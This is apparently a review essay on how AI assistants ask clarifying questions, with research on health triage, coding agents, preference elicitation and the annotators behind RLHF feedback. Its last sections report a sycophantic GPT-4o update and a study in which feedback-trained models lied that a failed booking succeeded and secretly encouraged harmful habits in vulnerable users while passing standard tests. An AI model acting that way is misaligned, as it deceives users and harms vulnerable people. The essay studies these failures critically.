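A model that can't ask has to rely on how the user presents the problem. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. They told it in the prompt to choose a level of care even if it would normally ask a question. Some versions included a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms.

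In borderline cases, where doctors considered either of two levels of care acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. Most shifts were towards less urgent care. In clear cases that needed prompt care, the remarks had no significant effect. They therefore mattered most in borderline cases, where a question would probably also have helped most. The study did not test whether a patient's own guess, such as "maybe food poisoning", has the same effect.

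The study is better known for finding that ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from only two scenarios, and 28 of the 33 errors were in the asthma scenario. In the other, diabetic ketoacidosis, the tool correctly recommended emergency care in 27 of 32 responses. Unlike the vomiting patient's opening message, this patient's message mentioned having type 1 diabetes. OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool.

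In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 cases on six other models. On the four emergency cases, the models recommended too little care in 17% of responses in the original format and 50% when they could answer in ordinary prose. Every prose error was a recommendation to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as less than emergency care. But 60% of the prose answers also advised more urgent care depending on something the patient was asked to check or report. A test that ends after one reply can't show whether the patient would have reported it.

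### Coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code also tend to go ahead without asking. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents shortened versions of 500 real reports of software problems and let them question a simulated user who had the full version. The agents did not ask unless told to. When they had to ask, all of them solved more problems. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many as it did with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many.

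Asking questions can help a great deal when the original request contains little information. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of them from the initial request alone, 49% after questioning a simulated client, and 75% when given all the requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that questioned the client, completing 67%. Real clients would probably be less helpful, because a second model checked each of the simulated client's answers for accuracy and completeness before the agent saw it.

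How often agents ask on their own depends partly on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Huang and colleagues tried five models in four harnesses on tasks with vague or missing information. The agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. When the request left out a rule about what the agent was allowed to do, agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke the rule every time. As with the vomiting patient, the request may not look incomplete to either the person or the model, though it is harsh to fail an agent for breaking a rule that nobody stated.

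How often agents ask for clarification depends on what the instructions leave unclear. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old files, and made the instructions vague in different ways. The agents asked more often as it became less clear which object the user meant. But as the user's intention became vaguer, they asked more often at first and then less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked 30% of the time at the clearest level, 63% at the third level and 50% at the vaguest.

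Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can see several old files and ask which one to delete, but has nothing specific to ask about when the user's intention is vague. If that is right, models will be better at asking for missing information than at helping someone who has not settled on a goal.

The stakes also had little effect on whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have limited effects and in 64.0% when it could affect shared or live systems. Under the value-of-information formula, they should be more likely to ask when a mistake would do more harm.

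### Why models answer too soon

The leading explanation is that annotators usually rate one reply at a time. A guess can look complete straight away, but the benefit of a question only appears in the next turn, which the annotator may never see.

In the maize example, a question was better than a guess if the farmer could probably answer it. But an annotator who sees only the first replies has to choose between advice that may well be right and a question that gives no advice. If annotators usually prefer the advice, training will teach the assistant to guess.

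*When and What to Ask* (2026) criticises most training and testing for assuming that a model answers a fixed question in a single step. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to simulate the later turns and score a clarifying question by the final answer it leads to.

The explanation is plausible, but none of these tests compared models trained on single replies with models trained on whole conversations. It fits the finding that a short instruction was enough to make models ask their questions before giving advice, which suggests that they could already do this but didn't by default. It doesn't explain why models differ so much. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs, depending on the harness, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2%. It also doesn't explain why models told to ask still missed the diabetes. Training on whole conversations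 might help with that, but only if the conversations included facts that users don't think to mention.

### The case for answering first

Some users ask one thing and leave, so a reply that contains only a question doesn't help them. Questions also take effort to answer. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) subtracts a penalty for long conversations from a model's score. K2-Think V2 had a fairly high success rate but a strongly negative score because it took too many turns. People may also stop reading questions that come too often. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, and they link this to fatigue.

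Answering first makes most sense when a mistake is easy to undo. If a chatbot suggests the wrong recipe, the user can ask for another, but an agent that deletes the wrong database may not be able to restore it. It is usually worth asking before a job like that, even if the question annoys the user.

An assistant can also state its assumptions in its answer for the user to correct, but the user has to recognise when one is wrong. Someone who calls their diabetes a "sugar problem" may not realise that ChatGPT's advice for people with "significant underlying medical conditions" applies to them.

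A better reply might begin, "If you have diabetes or take insulin, vomiting can be dangerous, so get medical help now." That would help even a patient who never wrote back, and reading it takes less effort than answering a list of questions. But the model would have to bring up the possibility of diabetes before the patient mentioned it, and most of the models Hua and colleagues tested did not do that even when told to ask questions first.

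## Experiments in drawing out what a user wants

Telling a model to ask questions makes it ask more, but it can still fail to ask the most important one. Some researchers have therefore changed the form of the questions, for example by showing people pictures to choose from. Others have trained models on simulated conversations, rewarding questions whose answers were useful.

### Answering questions instead of writing instructions

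Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether people tell a model more by answering its questions than by writing instructions. They called the questioning approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Each of 388 people spent five minutes conveying their preferences in one of three areas: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph, while others answered open or yes/no questions from GPT-4, or judged examples it had invented, such as an article on fusion cuisine. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

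Yes/no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in all three areas, although the difference for stealing bread could be due to chance. Across all question types, GPT-4's questions beat written paragraphs in only six of ten comparisons, or seven when the score also took speed into account. People generally found answering yes/no questions or judging examples less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph.

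For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information from the user. The difference may be noise, but some people's rules did not match their own judgements. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". This person could recognise an acceptable address but could not state the rule, so help with wording would not have fixed the mismatch.

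Li, Tamkin and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed what people wanted. They found no sign of this, as people who had answered questions and people who had written paragraphs gave similar judgements on the new cases. But each group had only 20 to 30 people, so the comparison could easily have missed a small shift. It would also miss an effect that pushed some people towards "yes" and others towards "no".

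### Training models to ask

GPT-4 had only instructions to guide its questions. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to ask better ones:

1. GPT-4 reads a request, such as which wine goes with steak, together with a description of an invented user. It writes an ideal answer for that user.
2. The small model sees only the request. It holds ten short conversations with another model that plays the user.
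3. The researchers keep the conversation that makes the ideal answer most probable, according to the original version of the small model.
4. They train the small model on its questions from that conversation, then repeat the process.

In an experiment with no real users, the trained model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks after two rounds. The researchers also had to train it on its own final answers, because a version trained only on questions became worse at answering. Training on GPT-4's ideal answers instead led the model to make things up, probably because those answers relied on facts about the user that never came up in the conversation.

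Models may answer prematurely because annotators rate one reply at a time. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) tried to fix this in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. For an ambiguous question, such as one about football that doesn't say which kind, they simulated one user for each meaning and had each user reply to the model's clarifying question. They scored the clarifying question by the share of users who then got the answer they expected. They scored direct answers the same way and let them win ties, which discouraged needless questions.

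For comparison, they trained the same models on scores from an ordinary reward model, which rates the question without access to what follows. Scoring the later answer worked better for all three models, by 4.4 to 5.6 points on a 100-point measure that combines precision and recall. Every model in this comparison always asked a question, so the result shows that ratings of single replies are poor at identifying useful questions, but not whether they also cause models to answer too soon.

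Learning when to ask proved harder. When a Llama 2 model could choose between asking and answering, its choice matched human judgements of whether the request was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice.

The gains may also be somewhat inflated. Scores rose even on questions with only one correct answer, where there was nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even then. But the simulated users knew the expected answer, and their replies may have hinted at it, although the researchers rejected replies that stated it outright.

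Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, simulated how a conversation could continue over several turns after each reply the assistant might give. They scored the whole conversation on the quality of the final result, subtracted a penalty for the amount of text to account for the user's effort, and added another model's rating of how interactive the exchange was. They then trained the assistant to favor replies that led to high-scoring conversations.

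They also tested the trained model with 201 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who wrote documents with an AI assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with ordinary ones, and people spent 10.4% less time. In simulated document writing, however, training improved interactivity much more than document quality. An untrained model instructed to ask questions scored 62 out of 100 for interactivity and 35.0 for similarity to the target document, while the trained model scored 92 and 36.8. The large rise in interactivity is not surprising, because the training rewarded it directly.

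The penalty for text is a simple way to account for the effort that questions require of users, but it is the same per word for everyone, even those who read slowly or type with their eyes.

### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

In October 2026, M R and colleagues reported a more direct way to measure what a model learns by asking questions. They had a model split detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, then hid between 1 and 15 details from each description.

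One description was of a road sign. The shortened request kept 14 details, including a yellow, diamond-shaped sign on a dark pole and two birds on a light pole nearby. It left out eight, among them that the sign shows a black horse and buggy, that the sky is blue, and that there is a tree. The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, saw only the request. It questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote a new description for an image generator. A judging model checked the new description for each hidden detail, and the assistant's reward was the share it had recovered:

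$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{hidden details that appear in the final description}}{\text{all hidden details}}$$

An assistant that recovered six of the eight details would score 0.75. The assistant tried each request 32 times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that request. A detail that is easy to guess, such as a blue sky, appears in most attempts, so it has little effect on which ones training reinforces.

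When the simulated user answered one question for every hidden detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one recovered 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, the untrained assistant recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%. Training therefore improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses.

The trained assistant still recovered 69.1% when simulated users could lose patience and stop answering. M R and colleagues had expected training with impatient users to teach an assistant to ask its most valuable questions first, but an assistant trained that way recovered slightly less (65.9%). Both trained assistants also tended to stop asking questions too early when they could choose when to stop, which reduced recovery by 7 to 13 points.

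The reward counts the tree as much as the horse and buggy, although most people would care more about the horse and buggy. The researchers also had a model estimate how important each detail was, but weighting the details by these estimates barely changed the results. The model based its estimates on the description alone. The training requests, unlike the request for a breakfast picture for a furniture catalogue, had no stated purpose, so the assistant learned to ask about what detailed descriptions usually contain, which may not be what a particular user cares about.

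### The test with 76 people

M R and colleagues then asked 76 people to recreate photographs with an image generator. Each person did six rounds, three with the original assistant and three with the trained one, for a total of 456. They wrote a request, answered as many questions as they liked up to 15, and received one image at the end. The averages per round were:

| | Original assistant | Trained assistant |
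|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final image with one generated from the person's first request, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The gain was nearly twice as large with the trained assistant, but small with both. A computer measured the similarity, and nobody asked participants whether they could see the difference. The trained assistant's advantage was clear when people answered three to five questions and undetectable when they answered none or one, as one would expect if the questions produced the advantage.

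People answered fewer questions with the trained assistant than with the original, but each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. The original assistant tended to ask narrow questions, such as what colour the lanterns were, while the trained one more often asked what the background or the whole scene should include.

The simulated user it practiced with probably encouraged this. The researchers found that 31% of the simulated user's answers revealed two or more hidden details. Most of the revealed details came in response to questions that named a topic without asking for the specific fact. Broad questions work well when the user answers fully, which a simulated user does without effort. The participants could do so too, because they only had to describe the photograph in front of them.

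For someone who finds writing hard, this could be a bad trade. The man with ALS who typed 6.5 words a minute with SpeakFaster would need more than two and a half minutes to type another 17 words, but could name a lantern's colour in a few seconds. It is also unclear why people stopped sooner with the trained assistant. M R and colleagues suggest that they felt they had said enough, but the longer questions may also have put them off.

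### Giving each question its own credit

M R and colleagues rewarded whole conversations, so a useless question in a successful conversation earned as much as a good one. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, published in September, scored each question separately. Their method, CIGAsk, calculates how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer:

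$$\text{credit} = \log P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{with the reply}) - \log P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{without the reply})$$

In one example, a user asks for a figure from a company's accounts, and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.45 before the user replies and 0.9 after the user says which year. The credit is then log 2, or about 0.69. If the user replies "I'm not sure" and the probability stays at 0.45, the credit is zero. A fixed copy of the model calculates these probabilities, so the model in training can't increase its credit by changing its own predictions.

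A separate bonus teaches the model when to ask clarifying questions. The model gains 0.3 for asking when a request is ambiguous, and loses 0.3 if it doesn't ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one.

On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, CIGAsk raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 0.581 to 0.795 out of 1. The trained model asked clarifying questions in response to 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones. With instructions alone, the same kind of model had asked them more often for clear requests (41.0%) than for ambiguous ones (32.9%).

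That is a big improvement, but only 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 typical requests, the trained model would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary.

The simulated user in CIGAsk is GPT-4o, which has been told exactly what the user means and would rarely reply "I'm not sure." This would limit how much the zero credit for that reply could teach a model to ask the maize farmer about stripes instead of chlorosis.

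CIGAsk and the method of hiding details both require the right result in advance, from an answer key or a complete description. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) avoids this by having several different models answer the same request. If the answers differ in meaning, the request probably needs clarifying, and the best question is the one whose simulated reply brings the answers closest together. This can miss an unclear request if the models all make the same assumption. Given "maybe food poisoning", for example, they might all recommend sips of fluid. *CLAIM* partly guards against this by having another model check whether the request lacks essential information, but that model may make the same assumption.

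### People with their own health questions

Google's Wayfinding AI, a health chatbot, is a better test of real needs because people used it for their own problems, such as knee pain and tinnitus. Sayres and colleagues developed it through three rounds of interviews.

In the second round, the chatbot gave long answers and put its questions in the middle or at the end. Only one person in ten answered any of them directly. Some did not notice the questions, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". The same could happen with the questions at the end of ChatGPT's reply to the vomiting patient, and even the right question gets the model no information if the user doesn't realise they are meant to answer it.

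The researchers then put the questions in the main column and the best answer so far in a separate one. In the United States, 130 people compared this version of the Wayfinding AI with an ordinary chatbot. They found it more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, progress towards their goal, or which chatbot they would choose for a future topic. They seem to have liked being asked questions without being convinced it was worth the extra time. Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 4.96 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with the ordinary chatbot.

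The two chatbots differed in layout as well as in how they asked questions, so the study can't show which change people liked. It also did not measure health outcomes.

### Choosing a format for someone who can't describe what they want

Someone who asks for "a speech for my dad's 70th" may not know what kind of speech they want. The assistant could ask an open question, offer a list of choices, show examples, or write a draft for the user to correct. None of the experiments in this section compared all four, but together they give some idea of what each is good for.

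An open question such as "What tone would you like?" requires the user to put a preference into words, which is what they find hard. Open questions are more useful when they ask about something the person already knows. In the GATE experiment, they worked particularly well for recommending articles, where GPT-4 asked people about their hobbies and the online communities they took part in. For the speech, the assistant could ask for a story about a time the father helped with something. The user can answer that without deciding on a tone first, and the story may help them choose one.

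*Yes/no and multiple-choice questions* take the least effort to answer, and the GATE results suggest that they are not necessarily less informative. However, the user can choose only among options the assistant has thought of. Adding an "other" option helps, but people who choose it usually have to explain what they meant in their own words.

Choosing between examples lets users recognise what they want instead of describing it. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses this approach for pictures. If a user types "an app icon for hiking", the system might ask what the main element should be and show images of a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail. To choose its next question, it multiplies its uncertainty about a feature by how much that feature is likely to affect the result. It keeps the images as similar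 as it can in other respects, so that choosing the mountain mostly indicates that the user wants a mountain. A panel lists the system's conclusions so far, which the user can edit.

In a trial with 128 people who chose their own projects, those who used the system rated the final image as 19.8% closer to what they had in mind than those who wrote and rewrote their own prompts, and did not report a higher workload. Wen and colleagues also found that the choices helped people discover preferences they could not put into words at first. The trial is some of the best evidence here on unformed wants, because nobody gave the participants a target. The lack of a target also makes the ratings harder to interpret, since part of the improvement could come from the choices moving people's ideas towards the image.

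In *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026), the user only has to pick the images they prefer, and the system works out how to change the prompt. According to M R and colleagues, however, this method assumes that the first prompt already contains the essential elements. If someone forgets to say that the picture should include a dog, and none of the images has one, picking the best of them won't show the system that they want a dog.

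Examples are also less convenient when the product is text. A person can compare four pictures at a glance, but comparing four speeches means reading all of them, which is a lot to ask of someone who reads with difficulty. Full speeches would also differ in so many ways that the person's choice would reveal little about why they made it. Two or three opening lines, read aloud, would be easier to compare.

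*Correcting a draft* gives the user something complete to react to, and saying "not so jokey" is much easier than describing the right tone. But the user has to notice what is wrong. In the smart-lock experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted many answers that broke requirements shown on the screen. A fluent first draft may also settle questions the user had not thought about, such as whether to mention a divorce. Drafts are therefore probably safest for things the user can judge easily, such as tone, and riskiest for medical or legal advice.

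An assistant can switch between question formats. M R and colleagues describe a design system called A-MPQC that moves between open, multiple-choice and yes/no questions depending on which ones the user answers or rejects. This seems sensible for people with communication disabilities, because the easiest format varies so much from person to person. For the speech, an assistant could first ask a question about the father, then offer a few opening lines with a "none of these" option, and only then write a full draft.

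### Whom the results cover

Most participants in these experiments could express themselves well. M R and colleagues admitted only native English speakers, whose opening requests had a median length of 74 words. By comparison, the chatbot prompts that Bassignana and colleagues collected averaged fewer than 30 words. The GATE experiment recruited English speakers, mainly through Prolific, and Wen and colleagues recruited the participants for their image trial there too. In the final Wayfinding study, 61% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree and 73% felt extremely confident using phone apps.

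The photograph task also removed most of what makes it hard to say what you want. Participants could see their target throughout, so they didn't have to remember or decide anything, and they could answer almost any question about it by looking. The only difficulty left was knowing which details to mention. Even so, they left out enough for better questions to help. But the task is very different from describing a grandmother's kitchen from memory, or a logo for a business that hasn't opened yet.

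A researcher could reintroduce these difficulties one at a time. To test people who are unsure of some of the facts, the researcher could show them the photograph for ten seconds and then remove it. To test people who haven't decided what they want, the researcher could give them only a purpose, such as a poster for a school fair. With no photograph to compare the result with, the researcher might ask participants a week later whether they would still choose the same poster over a few alternatives. The researcher could also run both versions with adults who are learning to read, giving some of them broad questions and others pictures to choose from, to see whether the format that works best for confident writers also works for them.

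## Who supplies the feedback that models are trained on

Most experiments on drawing out what people want have recruited confident writers. Developers have tended to choose the same kind of people to judge the responses used to train assistants.

Feedback comes from hired annotators, from users who rate replies while using a product, and from other models that judge replies against written principles. Developers usually combine these sources. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's training uses several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Annotators don't know what a user left out of a request, and users may be unable to judge the answer.

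### Who the annotators are

The best-documented early group of feedback providers worked on InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing website Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, selecting people who did well on a screening test. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that the test mainly measured how often applicants agreed with the developers about which text was sensitive and which responses were better. About 90% of the contractors who gave their education had an undergraduate or master's degree.

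The researchers also used a second group of annotators from the same suppliers, who did not take the screening test. These annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, so the suppliers' workers may have had fairly similar tastes before screening.

Other early teams of annotators were similar. The contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answered questions by searching the web, usually had a degree, and five of them supplied about half of the data. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025), Anthropic chose annotators who wrote well because it expected them to be better at judging which response was helpful.

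Developers have since disclosed less. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about annotators for GPT-4 and the work that followed it. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, also report that little is known about who annotates most of the data for reward models, some of which favour one dialect over another. OpenAI does mention that experts, whom it describes as experienced model designers, try out each new model before release. They may be very good at noticing odd behaviour but are unlikely to notice that a reply is too hard to read.

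Developers have sensible reasons to screen annotators. Someone who can't follow a long answer can't tell whether it is right, and some people click through tasks without reading them. But a test of fluent writing also excludes the people who could say whether a reader with low literacy can use the answer. It would still admit a barrister who knows little about boilers and could easily mistake a polished answer about them for a correct one.

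A developer could have different people judge whether a response is correct and whether its intended users understand it. For example, a pharmacist could check that advice about insulin is right, and a student in an adult-literacy class could listen to it and say what she would do next. Asking one person which response is better combines both questions into a single choice.

### How a majority's preference becomes a score

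Reward models commonly turn annotators' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here *r* is a response's score. If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that annotators will choose each one half the time. If one scores 1 point higher, it predicts that they will choose that response 73% of the time. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model so that its predictions match the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

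Suppose annotators compare a dense, thorough answer with a plain one. Nine in ten annotators are fluent readers and prefer the dense answer 80% of the time. The other one in ten has low literacy and prefers it only 10% of the time. If all of them make the same number of comparisons, the dense answer wins

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$$

of the time, so its score ends up higher by ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.0. An assistant that practises against this score learns to give everyone the dense answer, including people who would choose the plain one nine times in ten.

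Hiring more annotators with low literacy helps less than one might expect:

| Annotators with low literacy | Dense answer preferred | Score gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 20% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 43% | 50% | 0 |
| All | 10% | −2.20 |

The plain answer wins only if more than 43% of annotators have low literacy. If one person in five in the population reads with difficulty, a representative pool of annotators would still favour the dense answer, but by a smaller margin. That smaller margin could matter if the developer also rewards something else, such as brevity.

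Screening applicants by how often they agree with developers makes the imbalance worse. If the developers have the same tastes as the fluent annotators and everyone chooses independently, a fluent applicant will agree with a developer on 68% of these comparisons, and an applicant with low literacy on 26%. The applicant with low literacy would look like a poor annotator even though she is reporting her own preference accurately.

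The formula also ignores how much better one answer is than another for each person. Suppose nine in ten people are fluent readers. The plain answer is worth 9.5 points to everyone, while the dense one is worth 10 to fluent readers and nothing to the rest, who can't understand it. The plain answer is worth more on average, 9.5 against 9, but it loses the vote because most people slightly prefer the dense one. Asking people to rate each answer on a scale could reveal some of this difference, although two people who value an answer equally may rate it differently.

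### Two attempts to widen the pool

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of model replies from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote to up to four models at once, rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model whose reply they liked best. Unlike most annotators, they rated replies to their own messages.

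About 41% of the participants had no university degree. Kirk and colleagues put the share at 18% among 28 of Anthropic's early annotators, and at 2 of 19 among the InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey about themselves.

But the participants had to be able to write English. They were recruited through Prolific, screened for fluency in English, and asked to describe themselves and their ideal AI in a few sentences. The task didn't work on phones, which excluded anyone without a computer. Only 49 of the 1,500 participants described their English as intermediate or basic, and 43 had not finished secondary school.

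The researchers then simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, Americans as a whole did at least as well as when a representative 100 chose, but non-white Americans did worse. As in the worked example, the average hid a minority's loss. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite among the models that participant saw.

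In PRISM, replies that ended in a question mark also scored slightly higher, which is weak evidence against the idea that people dislike being asked questions. Many of those questions, though, may have been offers such as "Would you like to know more?" rather than requests for missing information. One participant complained that a conversation "was missing asking me questions".

Meta's Community Alignment dataset (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in a language other than English. Participants earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

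Annotators who rated responses in Hindi or Portuguese had to read their instructions in English. They also had to explain many of their choices in English so that managers could check their work, and the team removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations. This is a reasonable way to catch carelessness, but it can also exclude people who choose carefully and struggle to say why.

Zhang and colleagues are unusually open about who was missing from their sample. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and the team could not balance recruitment by education. In India, 82% of the annotators had completed post-secondary education. The team also aimed to match the population that already uses generative AI, so even a perfect match would have left out the half of American adults who never use chatbots.

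### When all the options are alike

Recruiting the right people doesn't help if none of the responses they see is what they want. Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, with samples that did reflect each country's education levels. Participants chose among responses that expressed different values, such as a religious or a secular reply to someone who was grieving. Their choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

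Developers usually generate the responses that annotators compare by running a model several times with some randomness. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four such responses contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security. Annotators can't teach a model to prefer these kinds of responses if they never see any.

The remedy was simple. The researchers asked one model to write four responses together and make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. Models trained on the more varied responses could learn each set of values, whereas models trained on the usual kind barely changed. (A model played the annotator in these tests, so they show what training can learn rather than what people chose.)

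The study was about values and did not vary reading level, but differences in reading level could easily cause the same problem. If all four replies to a question about a benefits letter are 200 words long and full of official terms, an annotator with low literacy can only pick the least bad. Asking for one reply in short, everyday sentences would at least give the annotator a plain answer to choose.

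### Telling the model who is reading

A reward model given the user's group could learn separate scores for each group. In the worked example, the dense answer would score 1.39 higher than the alternative for fluent readers and 2.20 lower for readers with low literacy. If each group received the answer most of its members prefer, the share of people with low literacy who got their preferred answer would rise from 10% to 90%, with no loss to fluent readers.

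It is hard to find out which users have low literacy. Few people want to say that they read badly, and a company that stores this information could leak it or use it to sell them things. If the system guesses from spelling instead, it will often be wrong. If 100 of 1,000 users have low literacy, a detector that correctly flags 80 of them but also flags one in ten of the other 900 will flag 170 people, 90 of whom are fluent readers. One of those 90 might be a nurse who writes in a regional dialect and wants the full clinical detail.

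Evidence from real users suggests that a written description of a person helps a model less than that person's own ratings. In *PRISM-X*, a follow-up two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 of the PRISM participants talk to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, participants rated a version trained on everyone's PRISM feedback 4.3 points higher than the ordinary model, and a version that had also learned from the individual's own ratings 5.8 points higher. A version given a written description of the person scored 3.6 points lower than the ordinary model.

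Descriptions containing only facts such as age, gender and employment did worst, with an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for those that also summarised the person's earlier feedback. The versions with descriptions were rated lower partly because they wrote shorter replies. Still, this gives little support for using people's demographic group to guess what they want.

The gain from personal ratings over pooled ones was only about 1.5 points. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a model trained on pooled feedback can already adapt a little, because people with different preferences ask for different things. A model might therefore learn to give plain answers to simply worded requests, without anyone labelling the user. People who read with difficulty would have to be in the pool and rate answers to their own requests for it to learn this.

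Participants also found methods that asked them what they wanted more acceptable than methods that inferred it, rating them 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53. An assistant could offer "short and simple" and "all the details" as buttons and remember the choice. It would not have to judge the person's literacy, and a fluent reader who is tired could also choose "short and simple".

### Ratings from users

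Users can rate replies without taking the screening test. By January 2024, people in 193 countries could give feedback on ChatGPT's replies, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). They can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they sometimes get two replies to choose between. But someone who finds a reply confusing may close the window without giving feedback.

A rating also depends on what the user knows at the time. The maize farmer may well click thumbs-up for a wrong diagnosis, because he won't discover the mistake for weeks. If he clicks thumbs-down, the developer still doesn't know whether the answer was wrong, too long or just unwelcome.

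In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse.

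Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the good results with users. It began withdrawing the update within days. This is the company's own early account and doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it shows that a version can please users and still serve them badly.

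OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where the result eventually becomes obvious, as with the maize, but it would help less where someone never learns that she could have claimed a benefit.

The PRISM-X experiment found a milder version of the same tendency under controlled conditions. The models trained on people's ratings were more sycophantic than the others by half a point on a ten-point scale, and participants gave sycophantic conversations higher ratings. Participants also preferred longer replies, and each extra 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of it being chosen. If that ratio held for larger differences in length, a reply that was 300 characters (about 50 words) longer than another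 would be chosen about four times in five. The invented 80% preference for the dense answer is therefore realistic for people like these, though a longer answer isn't always harder to read.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

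In another setting, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and only 2% would reward the assistant for encouraging a harmful habit. The assistant learned to recognise these users from background information about their character and to encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained assistant and the original model.

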